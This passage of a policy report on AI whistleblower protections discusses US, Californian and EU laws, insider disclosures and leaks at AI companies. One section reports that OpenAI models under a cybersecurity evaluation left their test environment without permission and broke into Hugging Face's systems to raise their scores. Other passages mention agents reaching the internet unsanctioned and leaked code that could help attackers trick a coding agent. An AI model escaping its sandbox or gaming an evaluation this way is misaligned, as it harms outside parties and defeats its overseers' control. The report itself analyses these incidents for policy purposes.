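It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The provision on security weaknesses would directly cover the engineer's concern.

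The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. Tech Policy Press notes that they have not required an imminent catastrophe. A vague fear that AI might someday go wrong would probably fail the test. A report that a particular model gives effective instructions for making a toxin, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass, would have a much better chance. The number of likely victims could help show that the danger was substantial, but the employee would not have to show that there would be at least 51.

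Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately. They argue that it would make the employee prove two things, the danger and the poor response, while letting the company defend itself by pointing to almost any action it took. The requirement is somewhat useful in a tiered regime because it encourages staff to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. But an employee who isn't included in executives' discussions of the danger may not know how they responded.

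Protected reports could go to a manager, the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to a federal court, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Successful claimants could get their jobs back, compensation, and double their lost pay plus interest.

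That last remedy is less generous to AI workers than it looks, because much of their pay can be equity and judges disagree on whether unvested equity counts as lost pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, so a court might leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. They want the bill to state explicitly that lost pay includes unvested equity. They also propose protecting workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, and fining companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

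The bill's definition of a covered individual may exclude staff of independent organisations that test models under an unpaid partnership with the developer. The bill protects reports of legal breaches only if the law broken is federal. An employee who reported that her company had broken California's SB 53 would therefore need that state's protection, unless the facts also met the bill's danger or security test.

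### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced, and trackers show no further action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

Its best chance has been the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). To become law, the amendment would have to be added to the Senate's bill and remain there after negotiations with the House.

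A broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains whistleblower protections. But according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Laws that apply to every industry would remain, so section 1102.5 would probably survive. Employees could still report breaches of law under it, but the draft would override the duties in SB 53 that currently make many AI safety failures reportable. How much protection employees lost would depend on how closely the federal duties matched the state ones.

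### Which recipients can handle a report

The claim that tiered whistleblowing rules keep sensitive AI information out of public view depends on recipients who can both keep the information secret and solve the reported problem. The table compares the main authorities to which AI workers can now report.

| Recipient | AI expertise | Power to act | Secure handling | Anonymity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
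| California Attorney General | Limited | Can sue over breaches of SB 53, with no clear mandate over lawful dangers | Covered employees' reports exempt from public records requests | No guarantee | No set duty |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Growing | No clear power to order changes | Limits on passing on reports | No guarantee | No set duty |
| EU AI Office | Specialist | Can order changes, restrict models and seek fines | Encrypted tool | Yes | Through the tool |
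| UK prescribed persons | Mostly in other fields | Strong within their own fields | Varies | Varies | No general duty |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Mainly finance | Strong if investors were misled | Confidential by law | Yes, through a lawyer | Limited |

California is better at keeping reports secret than at acting on them. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law because legislators recognised that releasing them could threaten public safety. The exemption does not mention reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, but another exemption, such as the one for investigative files, might cover them.

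The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass covered employees' reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but each extra recipient still makes a leak more likely. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' summaries of internal risks to staff who need to know, but sets no equivalent rule for employees' reports. A whistleblower's evidence might therefore be more detailed than the company's summary but less protected.

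LawAI found that California does not require outside channels to keep whistleblowers' identities anonymous or confidential. The Attorney General's annual statistics must not compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality, but that rule does not cover who sees an employee's name when she calls the hotline.

Officials may also struggle to assess the reports they receive. LawAI says both California offices need access to specialised expertise. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help, but one person cannot cover biology, cybersecurity and model evaluation. Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers who wrote a guide to the law, say the office started without its own reporting system for companies and gave out contact details in the meantime.

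California's biggest weakness is its limited power to act on what workers report. If a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the company follows a weak framework and releases a dangerous model, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee could prove that the danger was real and keep her job, but the release could still go ahead. She would then have a reason to contact a reporter even after using every protected route.

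There are no official figures yet on how many AI workers use these Californian channels. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals for the employee reports it has reviewed under SB 53. Those totals will leave out reports that stay inside companies. They may also be too small to publish in much detail, since even a report's topic could reveal who wrote it if only three or four people had reported. No comparable figures are available for the AI Office's tool.

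### The case for a government hotline

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a hotline or designate an office to receive and process reports. Federal transport laws already direct agencies to set up ways for workers to report security problems. With a similar channel, an AI worker would not have to work out whether her concern belonged with a securities regulator, a prosecutor or a member of Congress. LawAI also expects that an obvious place to report would encourage people who might otherwise do nothing.

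A single office could develop expertise in handling dangerous material. For example, its staff could tell the engineer not to send the access logs by ordinary email, or ask a safety researcher to describe a bioweapons test without the model's answers. A general hotline operator probably wouldn't know which details were hazardous.

If the law protected only reports to this office, sensitive information would stay among fewer people, but workers would depend heavily on the office's independence. If its director were close to a company, or under political pressure to ignore a popular product, an employee who went to Congress instead would lose protection. Congress could reduce this risk by letting people tell legislators that a report exists but share the technical details only with the office.

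Any such law would also need to deal with trade-secret claims. The existing federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so an employee who gives officials secret test results about a danger that breaks no law may be protected from dismissal but not from a trade-secret lawsuit. A new law could extend the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers made through the hotline.

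The office would need authority to act on reports as well as a way to receive them. In 2025, LawAI preferred to place it in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports, but only if the government kept a plan for the bureau to collect safety information from AI developers. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff test models and would understand the reports better. The center has no general power to stop a model's release, so it would need either new powers or a firm arrangement with an agency that could act before the release.

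## What AI insiders have made public

AI insiders who went to the press have mostly revealed how their companies behave, and little that would help anyone misuse or steal a model. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published summaries of 22 such cases, and none describes an insider disclosing instructions for causing serious harm. Outsiders who broke into AI companies' systems, and one company's own mistake, have exposed material that would be more useful to an attacker.

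### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI names the whistleblower in six cases. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and helped organise the Right to Warn letter. Frances Haugen revealed internal Facebook documents about the harm its products caused. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru left the company in a dispute over research on the risks of language models. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. Shane Jones warned that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could produce violent and sexual pictures.

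The other 16 cases, summarised in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, come from press stories that relied on unnamed sources between March 2025 and February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, although AIWI's own tally gives OpenAI six and xAI five. Sorted by subject, the 22 cases look like this:

| Subject | Named | Anonymous | Closest thing to a dangerous detail |
|---|---|---|---|
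| Harmful products | 3 | 4 | Which AI products have weak safeguards |
| Honesty, and treatment of researchers and critics | 2 | 4 | How OpenAI traces leaks |
| Government use and censorship | 1 | 3 | None |
| Safety staffing and testing | 0 | 3 | That testers can take months to find a dangerous ability |
| Business plans and model performance | 0 | 2 | None |

Abusers could have learned from the reports of weak safeguards which products to try. According to AIWI's summary of one story, xAI's chatbot Grok complied with about 90 per cent of requests to undress people in pictures. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking Grok for child sexual abuse material, which it sometimes produced. But Grok and Copilot Designer were already open to the public, so anyone could have found these weaknesses by typing a request.

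Some disclosures contain nothing that anyone could use to cause harm. In one, a Meta employee revealed a 200-page internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Keeping the document confidential would mainly have protected Meta.

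Some of the anonymous sources did not work for AI companies. A former Pentagon contracting official was the source for a story about xAI's $200 million defence contract, and federal employees were among the sources for another about the government using Grok to monitor its staff. Better reporting channels inside xAI would not have affected either story.

According to AIWI's case list, four of the six named whistleblowers raised their concerns internally first. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google for answers before he resigned. AIWI claims in its announcement that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every anonymous case, but its summaries don't support so strong a claim. According to one, safety teams at X and xAI repeatedly warned management. A few others mention staff who objected or left, but none describes a source who used a hotline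 or went to a compliance office. The sources may have done so without telling reporters, or reporters may have left it out to protect them.

### Two warnings that revealed no secrets

The best-known collective warning from AI insiders, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, contained no confidential information. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to TIME. Six stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

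The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- not to use contracts or the threat of lost equity to stop people from criticising the company over risks;
- to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

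The protection for trade secrets would not cover all dangerous information. Saunders, a signatory, defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that would help a competitor copy them. A list of prompts that get a model to give bioweapons advice would not fit that definition. Under the letter, the only limit on publishing such a list would be the signatories' promise to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

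OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* dates the hotline to April 2024, about two months before the letter. But the signatories had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent body, and a company hotline does not reach either. Google did not respond to reporters.

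In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's confidentiality agreements, and five senators wrote to its chief executive. Nobody has announced any action on the complaint. AIWI's case study credits the affair with influencing California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill, though AIWI called the direct link unknown in its own announcement. At least three signatories have continued to work in AI since speaking out. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic.

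Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a pattern at technology companies, in which executives support a safety or ethics team, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows and gradually cut its funding. Some of the team's members then go public. A hotline has limited use for these people because they object to a decision that the company's leaders made openly.

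More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up equity to leave and said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

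Anthropic's leaders largely accepted the criticism. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but set out a plan to keep building. An internal report would have told the company little it did not already know. The posts were about the direction of the whole industry, and they reached a huge audience without a leaked document.

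### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called reckless.

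AIWI's summary adds that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the earlier, longer period, and that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, supported the account.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. Software can now run many evaluations that people used to do by hand, so shorter tests are not always worse. But automation would not address the complaint that OpenAI tested the wrong version of a model, and it may miss an ability that testers discover only by spending weeks with a model.

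The story contained little information about hazardous capabilities. Readers learned that a newly released model might have dangerous abilities nobody had found, but the story did not describe any such ability or explain how to use one. Those most likely to benefit were customers, governments and outside researchers, who could use the story to decide how far to trust OpenAI's test results.

The published accounts don't reveal whether the eight sources had complained internally. They had few other places to take their concerns, because no US law set a minimum testing time, so a regulator would have had no clear breach to investigate. Under SB 53, an OpenAI employee could now report a breach of the company's safety framework to California's Attorney General, but the law would not protect any outside testers among the sources.

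### Aschenbrenner's security memo

The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI is the most relevant case for security information, but it is not among the 22 cases AIWI lists. Aschenbrenner joined the company in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms.

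He said the colleagues and leaders who read the memo had mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed executives about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. He said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers several months earlier, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that sharing ideas this way was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had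 already received a warning over a memo.

OpenAI denies that the memo led to his departure. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but disagreed with many of his later claims. Former colleagues interviewed for a Fortune profile remembered him as abrasive (Goldman, 2025), and he admits that he could have been more diplomatic. No public document establishes why OpenAI dismissed him. If the company dismissed him for a minor breach only because it had already warned him over the memo, then the memo contributed to his dismissal, even though the official reason was different.

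Aschenbrenner gave Patel no details of the security incident. A month later, two unnamed people told The New York Times about a hacker who had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The Star republished the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual.

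This may not have been the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times reported that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast, but OpenAI said in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate that it had dealt with the breach and told its board before he joined. He said the incident he described happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already an employee. Either he meant a different incident, which the public may still know little about, or one of the accounts has the dates wrong.

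The Times story is the clearest example of AI insiders revealing security information. The breach was more than a year old when the story ran, and the story did not explain how the hacker got in, so it would have been little use to another hacker. But it told the government and OpenAI's customers about a theft that the company had decided not to report.

Aschenbrenner took his concern to the top of the internal tier before he spoke publicly. OpenAI offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused, which left the company with less power to keep him quiet. His case suggests that punishing an internal report can lead to the publicity a company wants to avoid. But he also stood to gain from attention. That June he published a long essay on the future of AI and launched an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. In the UK,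 a tribunal would have to consider whether he went public for personal gain.

### What the collection cannot show

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 so far. It campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so it has a reason to choose cases in which speaking up was justified and effective. It asked the named whistleblowers to review their case studies, though not all replied, and it did not ask the companies to corroborate anything.

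AIWI reports that every named case had some impact on the company. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people rarely hear about whistleblowers who achieved nothing. AIWI also counts public scrutiny as an impact, and sometimes implies causes it has not shown. For example, it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a story about Grok, but police usually plan raids well in advance.

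The collection also cannot show that anonymous disclosure is growing. AIWI compares 16 anonymous cases from one year with six named cases from nearly a decade, but it tracked anonymous cases only during that one year. Journalists were quoting unnamed AI insiders before that year, as the Times did in its report on the OpenAI hack.

The biggest gap in the evidence on the containment claim is that the public rarely hears about concerns that a channel resolved. The famous intelligence cases have the same gap. The 22 cases also leave out anyone who secretly passed information to a competitor or a foreign government.

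Published stories may also make leaks look safer than they are. A reporter who receives internal documents chooses what to print, and a responsible one would leave out a working method for making a toxin. But the information has still left the company and may now be on a laptop with much weaker security.

Even a random sample of 22 cases would be too small to rule out dangerous disclosures. If 13 per cent of all AI whistleblowing cases contained seriously hazardous details, a random sample of 22 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them (0.87^22 ≈ 0.05). AIWI's sample is not random, so the true share could be higher than 13 per cent.

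### Hackers, spies and mistakes

Outsiders can also get AI companies' secrets without a whistleblower. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through third-party business software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the agents reached meeting records, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

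Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said the startup had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software without success, and had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

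Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so alarming results are good for its business. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the report for The Washington Post and concluded that the researchers had found significant problems. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, an unnamed government official told the Post that if such a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind.

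In September, the same autumn as Cathedral's break-in, someone used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Both intrusions became public because the people responsible were looking for flaws to report.

Spies can gather information without hacking a computer. Tangermann mentions the October 2026 arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives. If the accusation is true, a better hotline would probably not have prevented the bugging.

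A company can also publish its own secrets by accident. In 2026 Anthropic exposed source code for its coding agent, software that writes and runs code for users. The code included security checks, 44 switches for unreleased features and references to unannounced models, according to Digital Applied, which publishes AI advice for businesses. People copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Digital Applied warned that attackers could study the code to design malicious files that trick the agent into running hidden commands. If so, the accident would help attackers more than anything in AIWI's 22 cases.

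| Event | How the information got out | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hack, 2023 | An outside hacker | Staff discussions of AI technology |
| Story about the hack, 2024 | Two insiders told a newspaper | That the hack had happened |
| Story about OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Eight people told a newspaper | That safety tests had become shorter |
| Anthropic's source code, 2026 | The company's mistake | Security checks and unannounced models |
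| Cathedral's intrusion, 2026 | AI agents run by security researchers | Internal conversations, meetings and pay |

### How much whistleblowing rules could affect

Whistleblowing rules directly affect only people who want to expose a problem and care about legal protection, so they don't deter hackers or prevent accidents. Nobody knows what share of AI companies' dangerous leaks comes from whistleblowers, but an invented example shows why that share matters. Suppose intrusions cause 60 per cent of the expected harm from escaped AI secrets, accidents 15 per cent, theft by insiders 15 per cent and whistleblowers 10 per cent. If better reporting channels halved the harm from whistleblowers, the total would fall by 5 per cent. Even a law that silenced every whistleblower could reduce it by only 10 per cent.

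Better channels could reduce harm further by helping companies to fix weak security. If staff in the same example reported enough weaknesses to prevent one in ten intrusions and one in ten accidents, the expected harm would fall by another 7.5 per cent, which is more than the direct effect. Aschenbrenner's memo and the hypothetical engineer's warning about her company's model weights were both reports of this kind. A company that punishes such warnings may keep a weakness out of the newspapers but leave thieves able to exploit it.

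These shares could be badly wrong, because one catastrophic disclosure would outweigh many harmless ones. If a frustrated safety researcher published a model's complete instructions for a bioweapon, that alone could make whistleblowing the largest source of harm. Nothing in AIWI's collection is nearly as harmful. But some staff at frontier AI companies may now have access to such information, and past cases are a poor guide to what a very small number of people might do.

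Reporting channels also create new copies of sensitive information. Anthropic's anonymous reports go through an outside supplier's software, and Cathedral's agents got in through other companies' software. No account suggests the agents reached any whistleblower reports. But a report containing a dangerous test result would be valuable to a thief, and might be easier to steal than the model itself.

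Whistleblowers matter much more for evidence of misconduct. Hackers rarely break into a company to find out whether it has shortened its safety tests, and companies have little reason to announce that they have. A law that closed the public tier would therefore hide more information that is embarrassing than information that is dangerous. That effect might be modest, because US law already gives private-sector AI workers little protection for talking to reporters, and many of them talked anyway.

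## Which tier suits dangerous AI information

A warning about AI can usually leave out the dangerous details. For example, people can learn that a company released a model able to help with biological weapons without reading what the model wrote. The best recipient therefore depends on who can fix the problem and how much they need to know to fix it.

| Case | Internal recipient needs | Authority needs | Public needs | What would help an attacker |
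|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model gives real help towards a biological weapon | The full test, with prompts and answers | How much the model helps and what the company plans to do, with supervised access to the rest | That the model has this ability, and how the company responded | Prompts, answers and ways around the safeguards |
| Model weights are poorly protected | Access records and the systems affected | Roughly how many people can copy the weights, and what the company had promised | That the company broke its promises, preferably after the repair | Names of systems and accounts, and gaps in monitoring |
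| A company misreports its safety testing | The original results beside the published ones | Both versions, and who changed them | Which claim is false, and why it matters | Usually little |
| A model under test reaches an outside company's systems | Live records of what the model is doing | What happened, who was affected and whether it could recur | That it happened, what harm it did and what has changed | The flaws involved, until someone repairs them |

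### Biological weapons and stolen weights

In the first case, the company's own specialists need the prompts and answers to repeat the test and repair the safeguards. An authority can start with less information, and if officials doubt the result, they can read the answers at the company's offices without taking a copy away.

The public needs only a sentence or two saying that the model gives substantial help towards a biological weapon and the company plans to release it anyway. Even that carries some risk, because it tells would-be attackers which model to try. The risk is much smaller before the release, because outsiders can't use the model yet, and a warning then might still change the company's decision. But tiered rules can delay a public warning until after the release. On the EU's ordinary route, a worker may have to give an authority three months to respond, and by then the company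 may have been selling the model for weeks.

The prompts and answers could stay dangerous for years, but a security weakness usually stops being useful to attackers once someone repairs it. The engineer who found that hundreds of people could copy her company's model weights could therefore safely reveal much more after the repair. Software security researchers commonly work this way, telling a program's maker about a flaw first and publishing later.

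A manager with the right authority could cut off most of those people in an afternoon, and a regulator with the right powers could order it. A newspaper could only press the company to act, and its story would alert thieves. But in July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If a foreign intelligence service has already found the weakness, keeping it out of the newspapers mainly hides it from customers and legislators.

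### Misreported safety tests

The public tier suits misreported tests better than the other cases. The company has told the public something false, and a whistleblower can correct it briefly, for example by saying that the company tested an older version of the model or left out the tests that went badly. The internal tier is a poor choice if the executives who would handle the report approved the false statement, although a board member or an internal auditor might not have known about it.

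Staff of independent testing organisations may be the first to notice misconduct by AI companies. Gitau and colleagues expect them to see companies reporting results selectively, designing tests that predictably understate what a model can do, or misleading regulators. A tester could reveal any of these practices without explaining how to misuse the model. However, if the company hid a successful bioweapons test, correcting the record would also reveal what the model can do, so the tester should be as careful as in the first case.

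California's SB 53 does not cover every false report by a company. LawAI imagines a company that lies about test results showing that its model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI thought an early draft of the bill would probably not protect an employee who reported this, and the final law's list of catastrophic risks still does not mention conventional explosives. Companies may also resist scrutiny by calling test results trade secrets. Hattingh (2025) warns in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that this tactic could let developers avoid accountability under the new transparency laws.

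### A model that reached another company

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that raised their scores.

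OpenAI had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

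Only 19 days passed between the alert and Hugging Face's announcement. An employee who had challenged the decision through OpenAI's misconduct channel on 27 June might still have been waiting for a first update, which the company aims to give within 30 days. If the employee had filed the same report as an AI safety concern, it would have had no deadline. The employee could easily have chosen the wrong category, since OpenAI itself first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. The waits of about three months in EU and Australian law would have been far too long.

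The warning needed to reach someone at OpenAI who could stop the test, and then Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew who was behind the attack. But tiered rules don't clearly cover warning the victim of an attack. In the UK, an employee who privately warned Hugging Face would have to meet the same conditions as one who called a journalist. Australia's public route covers only disclosures to journalists and members of parliament, and SB 53's danger test covers only disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company. The employee could therefore lose protection for warning the company best able to limit the damage.

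Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because the California and New York laws require reports only of incidents that risk mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

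An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Readers learned that the breach was part of a pattern, but nothing that would help anyone repeat it. The employee also described a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which was more sensitive but arguably what the public most needed to judge the company's safeguards.

Publicity had some clear benefits. In the weeks after the event, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He had a commercial reason to say this, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly.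 But other companies could hardly check for the same problem until they knew about it.

### Disclosing only what is necessary

Australian and EU law already limit how much a whistleblower may reveal to the public. A worker could apply such a limit by writing the warning in one sentence, then adding only the details the recipient needs in order to act. The engineer might write that hundreds of people can copy the weights without anyone noticing. A regulator would also need proof, such as the access records, while a journalist might need only a second employee to confirm the claim.

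Some safety information is much less risky to disclose than the rest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch misuse or misbehaviour. Describing how a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests generally won't expose a weakness, but describing the software that monitors for violations could.

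Withholding only trade secrets would not keep all dangerous AI information out of public view. Saunders does not count facts about safety systems as trade secrets if those facts give the company no competitive advantage, so an insider could still reveal how a monitoring system works and help someone evade it.

It can be hard to tell in advance which details are safe. If one article names a supplier and another mentions when a team plans to move its servers, a thief might combine them to work out where and when to strike. The worker must also guess what a court will later consider necessary. Legislators could reduce the guesswork by refusing protection for publishing bioweapons prompts and answers, model weights or unrepaired security flaws, while protecting workers who accurately say that a danger exists and how serious it is. Such a list would go out of date quickly, but a safety researcher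 could understand it without a lawyer.

### Public summaries and confidential reports

Companies could divide their own reports in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues propose this for internally deployed models, which AI companies use for sensitive work such as research, training and testing other models. Each company would publish a high-level summary and send fuller, confidential reports to regulators, such as the EU AI Office, or to trusted evaluators, such as METR. The company would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if its use of the models changed significantly.

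The public might learn, for example, that a company uses its models to write code and generate training data, while an evaluator would learn exactly where in the training process the models are used and how much they do without human supervision. For some commercial secrets, such as how a new model is related to older ones, a short delay before publication may be enough. Illinois has put a similar idea into law. According to METR (2026), its SB 315 provides for redacted copies of auditors' reports and requires audits from the start of 2028.

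This arrangement could remove one reason to leak, because an insider has less to reveal if the summary already states a danger accurately. But the company writes both versions, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify them. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record. That may be optimistic, since a false record can hurt a company only if someone can show that it is false.

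An employee who has read both versions could tell the regulator which sentence in the summary is misleading. Outside testing can also help. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A stricter duty to publish could backfire, however, if companies stopped looking closely at their own practices to avoid having to report bad results.

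### A public tier for AI whistleblowers

The bill before the US Congress protects reports within the company, to officials and to legislators. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and a think tank, would also protect a worker who goes public in any of these situations:

- the worker has reported internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- the worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
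- the worker reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal excludes classified information. Otherwise it is looser than the EU directive, because an unanswered internal report could be enough to justify going public and the proposal sets no fixed waiting period. The engineer who had heard nothing for four months could probably go to a newspaper at once. The proposal does not define adequate action or a reasonable period. It also doesn't limit who may receive the information or how much the worker may reveal, so someone who feared an imminent bioweapons attack might claim protection for publishing a model's answers in full.

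AIWI had earlier criticised California's working group on frontier AI for not proposing a right to go public about imminent threats. But Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the new proposal, rejected a public tier in their guide as unprecedented in the United States. Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies have had a limited one since 1978, so "unprecedented" is too strong, but extending it to private companies would still be a large change.

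Gitau and colleagues also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation. Companies could innovate freely, and insiders would warn the public if risks arose. But a newspaper cannot test a model or order a company to withdraw it, so a regulator would often still need to act on the warning.

### What could go wrong

An insider may misjudge the danger. A false alarm embarrasses a company, which can respond by publishing more of its results. An insider who releases a hazardous detail, believing it harmless, makes a much worse mistake. Ganz and Koch would judge a worker's belief by what a reasonable person with similar expertise would think in the same circumstances. A software engineer with no training in biology would therefore face a fairly forgiving standard when deciding whether a bioweapons result is safe to share.

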